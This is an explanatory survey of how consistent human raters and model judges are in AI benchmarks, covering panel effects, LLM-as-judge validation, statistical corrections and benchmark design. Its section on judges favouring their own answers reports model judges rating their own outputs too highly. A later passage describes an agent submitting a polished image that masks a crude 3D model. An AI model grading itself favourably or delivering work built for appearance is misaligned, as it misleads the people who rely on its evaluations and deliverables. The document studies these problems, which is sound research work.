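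Differences between panels can also affect the models trained on their labels. In a 2024 repeat, a team at Heriot-Watt University had people relabel the sentiment of online comments, then trained the same two classifiers on the old and new labels. The new raters used the "mixed feelings" label 144 times, against 70 in the original. For the simpler classifier, changing the labels altered the test scores far more than rebuilding the program had, with a mean CV* of 47.7 against 7.7. For the other, a language model called BERT, the figures were nearly equal, at 24.1 and 22.7. BERT performed better overall with either set of labels. A reward model's scores could change in the same way if a new panel labelled its training data.

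## Replacing human raters with model judges

One way to avoid relying on a changing panel of human raters is to have a language model do the rating. A model judge receives the task, one or more outputs and written criteria, and returns a score or a preference. Developers have to train a reward model on labels before it can score outputs, but a general-purpose model needs only a prompt. Another laboratory can send the same prompt to the same judge next year, provided the company running the model hasn't changed or withdrawn it.

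A model judge can score answers consistently and still miss differences that people easily see. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92%. Nine people rated the same answers, and the average correlation between any two people's ratings was 0.97. The judges' scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.28 and 0.34. Both judges are weak by current standards, so newer ones may do much better.

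Researchers validate a model judge by comparing its scores with human ratings, usually by calculating a correlation. The result depends on which people supplied the ratings, so validation brings back the reliance on human raters that the judge was meant to remove.

### One judge, two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, measured how much a model judge's agreement with humans depends on the choice of human panel. SummEval, a test of automatic summarisation, contains 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the dataset keeps the two panels' ratings separate. Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rate all the summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average.

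| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The same judge would look fairly good in a paper that used only the experts' ratings and useless in one that used only the crowdworkers'. The experts' average predicts the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge does, so the judge's weakness can't explain its low correlation with the crowdworkers. Across six judge models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

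Measuring reliability does not reveal the problem. The reliability of the average rating is 0.82 to 0.83 for the crowdworkers, depending on the quality being rated, and 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts. By the usual standards, both panels are reliable enough to serve as targets for a model judge.

A different calculation does separate them. Narayanan grouped the ratings by the system that wrote the summary and computed:

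η² = variation between the groups' averages ÷ total variation

If η² is 0, every system has the same average rating. Random scores would give slightly more than 0, because the 16 systems' averages would still differ a little by chance. With 1,600 summaries, the expected value is 15 ÷ 1,599, or 0.9%. The same calculation also works with the ratings grouped by article.

| Source of the ratings | Variation explained by system | Variation explained by article |
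|---|---|---|
| Judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The crowdworkers' ratings differ between articles but not between systems, which a summarisation benchmark is meant to compare. Anyone who already has the ratings can check whether they differ between systems. Narayanan calls this check necessary but not sufficient, since a panel can rate systems differently for a bad reason, such as summary length.

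The cause of the split is unknown. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated everything twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, so the panels differed in procedure as well as in people. Narayanan warns against concluding that the crowdworkers were careless. SummEval had screened them, and they agreed with one another.

The crowdworkers' agreement with one another is puzzling. About 83% of the variation in their average ratings is reliable, yet the article being summarized explains at most 16% of the variation and the system that wrote the summary explains almost none. They must therefore have agreed about many individual summaries without rating any system clearly higher overall, although the experts saw large differences between systems. This could have happened if someone mistakenly attached the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of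 the right articles. That would preserve their agreement with one another but erase the differences between systems. Narayanan's controls for noise, summary length and a tendency to give one overall impression don't test for this. SummEval reports the same near-zero correlation between the two panels, so any such error would probably date from the original data. It would weaken the case that crowdworkers and experts saw quality differently, and the reliability figures wouldn't reveal it.

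The study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. It is hard to extend because most datasets lack the necessary ratings. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges and found that only SummEval allows the study's check on individual items. Others merge the raters into one label, have only one panel, or cover only one system's output.

### Comparing a judge with a person fairly

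Even with a suitable panel, a correlation of 0.55 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. Researchers commonly compare the judge's agreement with the panel's average to the agreement between two individual raters. This favours the judge, because an average contains less noise than one person's rating.

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, two raters correlate at 0.50. The average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A model judge exactly as noisy as a person would correlate with that average at √(0.5 × 0.75), or about 0.61. The judge would seem to outperform people if this figure were compared with the 0.50 correlation between two raters.

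*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by holding out one rater at a time and comparing that person's ratings with the median of the others. It reanalyses three software benchmarks, using the judge that did best in each original study. GPT-4-turbo rated 1,163 code summaries, GPT-4 rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to the code), and Mistral Large rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

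| Quality rated | Raters with one another | Judge with the panel's median | Held-out rater with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Code summaries, content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

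In the last two rows, the judge agrees with the raters more than they agree with one another, but no more than the held-out rater does. The gap for readability could still be due to chance. The judges also fell short on the conciseness and fluency of the code summaries.

#### Contested items

Earlier researchers noticed that model judges seem to do best on the items that people dispute most. On the half of the commit messages where the six ratings of the "why" spanned at least two points, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. Much of that gap arises because GPT-4 was compared with the median and the raters were compared with one another. Held-out raters' agreement with the median was 0.57.

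On the most contested code summaries, where all three raters gave different scores, GPT-4-turbo keeps its lead even against a fair baseline. It scored 0.41 to 0.45 for content, while held-out raters scored about zero. He and colleagues attribute this gap to how researchers select the items. Choosing summaries because three particular people disagreed about them guarantees that those three will agree poorly, but it doesn't affect a judge who played no part in the selection.

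To test this explanation, they had one human rater act as the judge, while the other two determined which summaries were contested and also supplied the baseline. The human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo under the same conditions. A person gets at least as large an advantage from the selection, so GPT-4-turbo's lead is not evidence of superhuman judgement.

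Selecting only items that all the raters scored the same also distorts the comparison, because human agreement is then 1 by construction and every model judge looks poor. When the unanimous commit messages were chosen using only the other raters' scores, a held-out rater's agreement fell to 0.93 on what had changed and 0.76 on why. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the held-out rater.

#### Newer judges and a single score

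He and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two methods that combine several model judgements. None beat the original judge on more than four of the nine comparisons. The test somewhat disadvantaged the newer models, because the original studies had picked the best of several judges and prompts, and the newer models had to reuse those prompts. The clearest exception was readability, where the two combined methods scored 0.52 and 0.46, above the held-out raters' 0.40. But one of them, SE-Jury, scored below zero on the conciseness of code summaries, so a developer would have to test the method again for each quality.

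To rank many judges, the paper proposes a single score called Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item, the score uses the average distance in points between the human ratings and three sets of scores: the judge's, the other humans', and scores drawn at random from the usual spread.

score = sum of w × (random distance − judge distance) ÷ sum of w × (random distance − human distance)

The weight w is the random distance minus the human distance, or zero if the difference is negative, so items on which raters agree count most. If three raters all give 5 on a five-point scale, the random scorer is 2 points away on average. A judge that gives 4 is 1 point away and scores 0.5 on that item. GPT-4-turbo scores 0.57 in Java and 0.66 in Python when judging the content of code summaries.

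### When judges agree with each other

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement among several model judges can substitute for human ratings when none are available. Three people and five model judges rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people |
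|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agree with each other about as much as people agree with each other, but they agree much less with people. They seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. Their agreement with people is 58% and 66% of the level among people on these two criteria, and 88% on task quality, which measures whether an answer meets requirements that a reader can verify.

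Averaging more judges does not remove the errors they share, which also weakens the ReproNLP checks that used panels of models. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no number of these judges would match a held-out person on the first two criteria. Converting their results into correlations makes the shortfall look modest. For hallucinations, the correlation with the average of two people is about 0.29 for one judge, 0.41 for five judges together, and 0.44 for a held-out person. For linguistic acceptability, the figures are 0.25, 0.38 and 0.43. Five judges are therefore a passable replacement for one additional rater here, but not for the whole human panel.

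In the small study *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three judges rated how thorough each step of the analysis was. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among judges and 0.09 among students), but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

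The students rated more consistently than you would expect from their agreement score of 0.09. Their scores fell within a point of each other 87% of the time, but they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, which left little variation to agree about. The low reliability of their ratings also limits how closely any judge could match them. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's rating, the average of three has a reliability of 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is fair by comparison, and we can't tell from the study how much of the remaining gap comes from the judges. The judges didn't always agree with each other either, and their alpha for conciseness was just 0.08.

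### A benchmark where people and a judge agree

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) reports almost perfect agreement between rankings from human raters and those from a model judge, on a subject that sounds like a matter of taste. The benchmark has 236 questions about language and literature, such as what a character's ambiguous reply implies or how a rewritten passage changes the original. The expert who wrote each question also wrote an ideal answer. Six of these experts scored 17 models' answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.6 Sol used the same rubric and ideal answers to score answers to reworded versions of 222 of the questions.

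The two rankings correlated at 0.988. Thirteen models had the same rank in both, and the experts and Sol agreed on the better model in 132 of 136 pairs. Agreement on individual questions was much weaker: the correlation was 0.62, and scores differed by at least one point in 21% of cases. The experts and Sol never scored the same answers, so some of those differences must come from the answers themselves.

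A ranking can stay the same despite that much disagreement because each model's score averages 222 questions. The typical difference on one question was 0.42 points. If such differences are independent, they move a model's average by only about 2 percentage points, while the experts' averages ranged from 2.5% to 72.3%. Sol was also about 6 points stricter overall, which by itself doesn't change the order. Raina and colleagues likewise found that their judges agreed weakly with the students on individual cases but ranked the three prompting methods in the same order.

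The ideal answers also matter because the people who wrote them had already decided what a good response must contain, so the judge's task was closer to checking than to forming an opinion. Mukherjee and colleagues' task-quality criterion is similar, while a judge of linguistic acceptability has to supply its own standard. An ideal answer also influences both the experts and the judge. If it overlooks a valid interpretation, both will mark that interpretation down, and their agreement will hide the mistake.

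A judge also has to be able to use the ideal answer. Qwen3 14B had the same materials as Sol, but its ranking correlated with the experts' at only 0.82, and it placed the model GPT-OSS 120B second, while the experts and Sol placed it eleventh. One question was about a joke in which a man in a loud shirt gives a friend a gardener's phone number. Asked where he got "this number", he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an item of clothing. GPT-OSS invented a vinyl record and said the joke was about its track number. Qwen gave this explanation full marks, while Sol gave it zero.

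LALA therefore supports using a strong judge to rank models that differ widely, on questions with agreed requirements. It offers less support for separating models that are close, or for using individual judgements as training rewards. The study has only one human score per answer, so it can't measure how well the experts agreed with each other. The experts ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro second and Sol third, but Sol reversed that order, ranking itself above Gemini.

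### Judges that favour their own answers

Sol's rating of its own answers may be an example of self-preference, in which a judge rates its own output more highly than it deserves. Sol could see which model had written each answer. But Sol and the experts scored different answers, so Sol's may really have been better.

The same ambiguity affects much of the older research. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own output to a weak rival's may be right. To measure the bias, researchers need an independent assessment of the same answers.

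*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference on medical questions by comparing each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and judges favoured other models from their own family about as much as themselves. The outside judges are also models, so the method measures how far a judge departs from its peers and could miss a bias they all share.

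Model judges can favour their own outputs even when they grade with a detailed rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias on coding and health questions when judges checked individual criteria. The bias grew with answer length and was stronger when the judge correctly identified the output as its own. One proposed explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable, but the bias remained in comparisons limited to highly predictable outputs. It was large for coding and slight for health.

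Mukherjee and colleagues found no such effect in the health part of their data, where judges rated answers from their own model family the same as other judges did, to within 0.035 standard deviations. Only two of the models that wrote answers shared a family with a judge, so this evidence is weaker than the two positive results, but it suggests that the bias varies with the models and the task. Since anonymizing the answers barely helps, it is safer to choose a judge from a different family than any model in the comparison.

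### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers can also measure a judge's errors and correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) considers tests that each output either passes or fails. People and the judge both label a small random sample, and the judge alone labels a much larger set.

Suppose people and a judge both check 200 letters of advice for harmful suggestions:

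| | Judge flags the letter | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it harmful | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| People call it acceptable | 16 | 144 | 160 |

The judge catches 32 of 40 harmful letters, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%. It wrongly flags 16 of 160 acceptable ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. These rates connect the share of letters the judge flags with the share that people would call harmful:

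share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true share

If the judge then flags 2,260 of another 10,000 letters, or 22.6%, the true share of harmful letters is (0.226 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 18%. The uncorrected figure is too high because false alarms among the many acceptable letters outnumber the harmful letters that the judge misses.

The correction is also uncertain, because 40 harmful letters give only a rough estimate of the TPR. Feng and colleagues account for this when setting the pass mark. In this example, they certify that fewer than 25% of a model's letters are harmful only if the judge flags at most 23.5% of them. This keeps the risk of wrongly certifying a model at the 25% limit to about 5% at most. The judge flagged 22.6%, so the model passes.

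#### Getting more from the same labels

This simple correction estimates the share of harmful letters less precisely than the 200 human labels alone, with a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points compared with 2.8. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge improves their test, and this judge doesn't meet it. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would meet it and would lower the standard error to about 2.0 points.

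Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use maximum likelihood, which looks for the true share and the judge's error rates that make all the observed labels most probable. Without further restrictions, the estimate in this example works out as:

true share = share flagged × harmful share among flagged letters + share passed × harmful share among passed letters

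In the human sample, 32 of the 48 letters that the judge flagged were harmful, as were 8 of the 152 that it passed. The judge flagged 22.6% of all 10,200 letters, so the estimated share of harmful letters is 0.226 × 0.667 + 0.774 × 0.053, or about 19.2%.

| Method | Estimated share harmful | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 20.0% | 2.8 points |
| Simple correction | 18.0% | 3.3 points |
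| Maximum likelihood | 19.2% | 2.1 points |

Maximum likelihood makes the 200 human labels worth about 340. Labelling more letters with the judge would add almost nothing, because the gain has a ceiling:

equivalent human labels = actual human labels ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, about 0.65 in this example. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judge labels would make the 200 human labels only as useful as about 346. Making them as useful as 400 would take a correlation of 0.71.

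Shen and colleagues then restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the human sample. In the example, the true positive rate would have to lie between roughly 71% and 86%. This restriction introduces a small bias but reduces random error. On tests of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Estimating separate error rates for cases where the judge was more or less confident lowered that error by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

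These methods assume that the human sample and the larger set come from the same model. A judge may well make different errors on different models' output, particularly on its own. A leaderboard of 20 models would therefore need 20 human samples, unless its operators could show that the judge's error rates carry over from one model to the next.

#### When the human labels are the problem

The corrections treat human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues say that their certificate holds relative to those labels and inherits any bias in them. They leave subjective tasks, where people disagree about the right label, to future work. If the labels came from the psychiatrist who required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, the corrected failure rate would reflect that requirement. Her colleague's labels would produce a different rate, and the calculation would be equally valid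 for both.

On SummEval, the judge's scores separate the 16 systems, but correcting them to match the crowdworkers' ratings would make the systems all look about equally good. Narayanan's variance test would detect this problem before anyone applied the correction. It would probably not flag the crowdworkers who ranked a machine translation above a professional translator's, because their ratings did separate the systems.

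## Designs that make human-judged benchmarks more repeatable

Whether a second panel of raters reaches the same verdict as the first depends on how researchers choose items and raters, what they ask the raters to do, and what records they keep. Correcting a model judge to match the first panel doesn't make the second panel agree. Each of these design choices has drawbacks, and researchers can calculate the gain from some of them in advance.

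### Where the error in a score comes from

Suppose a benchmark compares two systems that write letters of advice. For each request, a rater scores both letters from 1 to 7, and the researchers record the gap between the scores. Each gap has four parts:

recorded gap = true average gap + item effect + rater effect + leftover noise

Item effects arise because a system may be better at advice about jobs than at advice about families. Rater effects arise because people differ in how much better they find one system overall. Someone who likes bluntness will favour the blunter system by a larger margin on almost every request. The leftover noise comes from slips and from one person's reaction to one particular letter. A rater's general strictness cancels out because the same person scores both letters.

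If these parts vary independently and the raters share the work equally, the average gap has this variance:

variance = item variance ÷ items + rater variance ÷ raters + noise variance ÷ ratings

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Suppose the rater effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With three raters, these effects contribute a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √3, or about 0.17, however many items the raters score. With thirty raters, it falls to about 0.05. The table also includes item effects and noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 point.

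| Items | Raters | Raters per item | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 300 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | 300 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 30 | 1 | 300 | 0.10 |

Giving the same three people ten times as many items barely helps. The last design has a little over half the error with a tenth of the ratings, because 30 people each rate ten different items. The total number of raters in the study matters here, as distinct from the number of raters per item.

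Uneven workloads also reduce the benefit of a large panel. If one of five raters does 60% of the work and the others do 10% each, the panel is only as good as 2.5 raters with equal shares (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares). This can easily happen on crowdsourcing sites, where fast workers often take as many items as they like.

More raters mean more recruitment and training. When each item gets one rating, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is:

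items per rater = (standard deviation of item effects and noise together ÷ standard deviation of rater effects) × √(cost of training a rater ÷ cost of a rating)

In the example, the first ratio is 1.41 ÷ 0.3, or 4.7. If training one rater costs as much as 20 ratings, each rater should do about 21 items. A team that trains three people and gives each hundreds of items is probably spending its money badly, unless training is extremely expensive.

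### Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied whether it is better to divide a fixed number of ratings among many items with a few ratings each, or among a few items with many ratings each. They looked at tasks such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, where people's labels serve as the standard and two models try to reproduce them.

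The researchers used a simulation to find the smallest number of ratings at which a statistical test could tell a better model from a worse one. For each item, the program drew the share of people who would choose each label, based on a real dataset. It drew both the human labels and the better model's labels from those shares. It drew the worse model's labels from a mixture of 70% those shares and 30% random ones.

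The answer depended mainly on the metric. One metric counts how often the model's majority label for an item matches the human majority label. Another, total variation, compares the full distribution of labels. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget among those tested, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset | Majority label: ratings | Majority label: per item | Full spread: ratings | Full spread: per item |
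|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job-related tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When a benchmark compares majority labels, few ratings per item usually work better. Suppose 80% of people call a comment toxic, and the better model says "toxic" 80% of the time and the worse one 65%. If each model and a random person give one answer each, the better model matches the person 68% of the time and the worse one 59%. With a hundred answers each, both models' majorities are almost always "toxic", so the difference between them disappears. Total variation compares 80% with 65% directly, but estimating those shares takes many answers.

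Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers split them to suit the metric. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more items.

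The extreme figures in the table may not hold for real models. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 per item covers a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because it degrades the worse model by the same proportion on every item. Real models have strengths and weaknesses, so the one that is worse overall may well be better on those eight comments. Pandita and colleagues have not checked their results against new ratings because, they say, collecting them was beyond their budget.

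The simulation also draws every label independently, as if a new person rated each item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings and keeping track of who gave them. One of their datasets has 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters labelled for safety. The table gives the number of ratings needed to detect a model with 20% of its responses randomly altered.

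| Measure | New raters drawn for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label accuracy | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| F1 score of majority labels | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of items on which the better model is closer to people | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Average difference in label shares | 1,000 | 2,500 |

In another dataset, each group of raters labelled a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the required budget two- to fivefold on all eight measures. These multiples are rough because the researchers tested only nine budgets, with large steps between them. Even so, they show that a sample-size calculation can set the budget far too low if it treats every rating as independent.

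#### Evidence from professional translators

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommended the opposite on ratings per item. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, with three people rating each document, and simulated repeat studies by drawing subsets of those ratings. They measured stability as the chance that every statistically significant difference in one study points the same way in another. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

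The variance formula explains this result. If the numbers of raters and ratings are fixed, spreading the ratings over more items lowers the item term and leaves the others unchanged. One rating per item is therefore the best choice for comparing average scores. Several ratings per item are worth collecting when a benchmark measures the spread of opinion, or when researchers need to know how noisy the ratings are. A team can serve both purposes by collecting one rating for most items and several for a small random subset.

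Riley and colleagues found a larger gain that costs almost nothing. Rankings for English to German were about twice as stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document as when translations went to raters without this rule. If different people rate different systems, a system can rank higher just because its raters were more lenient. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread helped most in studies that had not grouped the translations this way.

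Dividing the work equally among raters made rankings more stable for English to German but less stable for English to Chinese. The researchers attribute the second result to noise in the ratings of individual documents, and still recommend equal shares together with careful training. They warn that their advice may not suit less experienced raters.

### Expert graders on realistic work

Three benchmarks from 2025 use experts' judgement in different ways. For HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build a test of 5,000 health conversations and wrote the criteria for marking answers. In the other two, people judge finished pieces of work.

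In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compare deliverables such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents without being told who made them. The experts who created the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of experts' time.

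Pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half agreement when only one of them called a tie. That is close to the 73% among the InstructGPT contractors, although these graders knew the work professionally. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings. An automatic grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and less often when it graded strong OpenAI models.

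The design spreads the overall score across many tasks and graders, in line with the variance formula. Scores for a single occupation rest on only five tasks, so they are much less certain. The comparisons were also not completely blind, because the writing style could reveal which model produced an output. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

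*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has evaluators judge AI agents' work on 240 freelance projects, such as a product animation or an architectural plan. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators see the client's brief, the professional's work and the agent's work. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's, and write a justification.

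These evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but even the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time, so the evaluators' agreement rate is weak evidence that they would accept the same projects.

#### Later scores

Raters are less likely to agree by chance now that agents have improved. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Two raters who each accepted work at random at Fable 5's rate would agree only 73% of the time, so a new agreement figure would be more informative than the original one.

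Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents stronger software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the others $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Small gaps are also uncertain. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by five of 240 projects, or about 2.1 percentage points. The choice of projects alone gives that gap a standard error of about 2.4 points if the two agents' results are independent.

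In GDPval's original results, Claude Opus 4.1 led, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but that worst-case performance was a third lower and remained unreliable in emergencies. These figures predate several generations of models.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its evaluators with an AI agent that opens and inspects the files. It tuned the judge to give four older systems the same overall success rate as people did, 3.3%. On the two newer models, the judge then gave far too many passes:

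| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its errors on older models did not predict its errors on newer ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The judge can miss this kind of flaw, which an evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice.

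### Whether detailed criteria capture quality

Written criteria replace one broad question with several specific ones. Raters might check whether a letter of advice mentions the notice period, includes a question about savings and stays under 300 words, instead of judging whether it is good. Raters will agree more on these specific questions, but a letter can meet all three criteria and still be cold and unhelpful.

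Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed criteria for each Remote Labor Index project, but found that work could meet them and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They had evaluators judge each deliverable as a whole instead. Detailed criteria also don't guarantee agreement. The psychiatrists, for example, read one criterion in two ways.

The translation ratings are better news for detailed criteria. Riley and colleagues' translators marked individual errors, as in Freitag and colleagues' study, and did not give overall scores. The researchers compared how pairs of translators ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

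| Language pair | Ranking on a single document | Ranking on all shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| English to Chinese | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The translators often ranked the systems differently on a single document, so the criteria did not force them to agree. Across many documents, though, they mostly judged the same systems to be better. A human translation ranked first of 13 in Chinese and second of 15 in German, as it should if the error marks measure quality.

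GDPval suggests that a checklist can capture part of what experts want. The researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for cut-off text, overlapping graphics and similar faults before submitting them. This removed a defect that had affected more than half of its PDFs, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The experts had no such checklist, so the gain shows that these faults mattered to them without prompting.

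Criteria probably work best when experts already agree on what makes the work bad, as they largely do for mistranslations. They work less well when quality depends on how the parts fit together. Benchmark designers can test whether the criteria capture quality by having one group score the outputs against them and a separate group choose the better output without them. If the second group repeatedly rejects the outputs that scored higher, the criteria leave out something important.

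The people who write the criteria also add variation. If one person writes them all, that person's view affects every score, and hiring more graders won't reduce that effect. HealthBench reduces this problem by using many physicians. If their standards varied as much as the raters' in the example above and they shared the writing equally, the standard error with 262 writers would be only 0.02 points. This standard error doesn't account for views that most physicians share and patients don't.

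### Records that let others repeat the work

Good records let other researchers find out how consistent the raters were, though they don't make the raters more consistent. They are easy to keep during a study but hard to reconstruct later. ReproHum eventually obtained full details for only 13% of the papers it pursued.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), by Shimorina and Belz, is a form for recording the details of a human evaluation, such as how many people took part, how the researchers recruited and trained them, what they saw on the screen, and the exact question and response options. Filling it in before the study starts can also reveal decisions that nobody has made yet. Dhar and colleagues found related advice in their literature review, including running small pilot studies and registering the plan in advance.

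Evaluation cards summarise a model's results across many tests. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and designed a card that lists the languages tested and, for each ability, the benchmark, metric, score and prompt style. They filled in cards for existing models to see what was missing. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the card gives no metric for six of the eleven ability tests and no safety results.

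The format has no field for the raters in human-judged benchmarks. The card for the model OLMo 2 lists a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers, but does not name the judge. A card could add a line giving the number of raters and who they were, or the name of the judge, with a link to the datasheet.

The most useful thing to publish is every individual rating, with a consistent code for each rater. Without these codes, nobody can estimate the rater term in the variance formula. Pandita and colleagues name the shortage of such data as the main constraint on their follow-up study. Individual ratings also let others recalculate agreement, look for groups of raters with different tastes, or check for coding errors. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since a code together with someone's age, country and profession may identify a member of a small panel. Researchers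 can reduce this risk by using random codes and publishing personal details only in broad categories.

### Changes in the raters over time

Scores on a leaderboard that runs for years can drift even if the rating instructions stay the same. Raters become stricter as they get used to better answers, and new raters replace earlier ones. A model tested in 2026 may then score lower than an equally good one tested in 2024.

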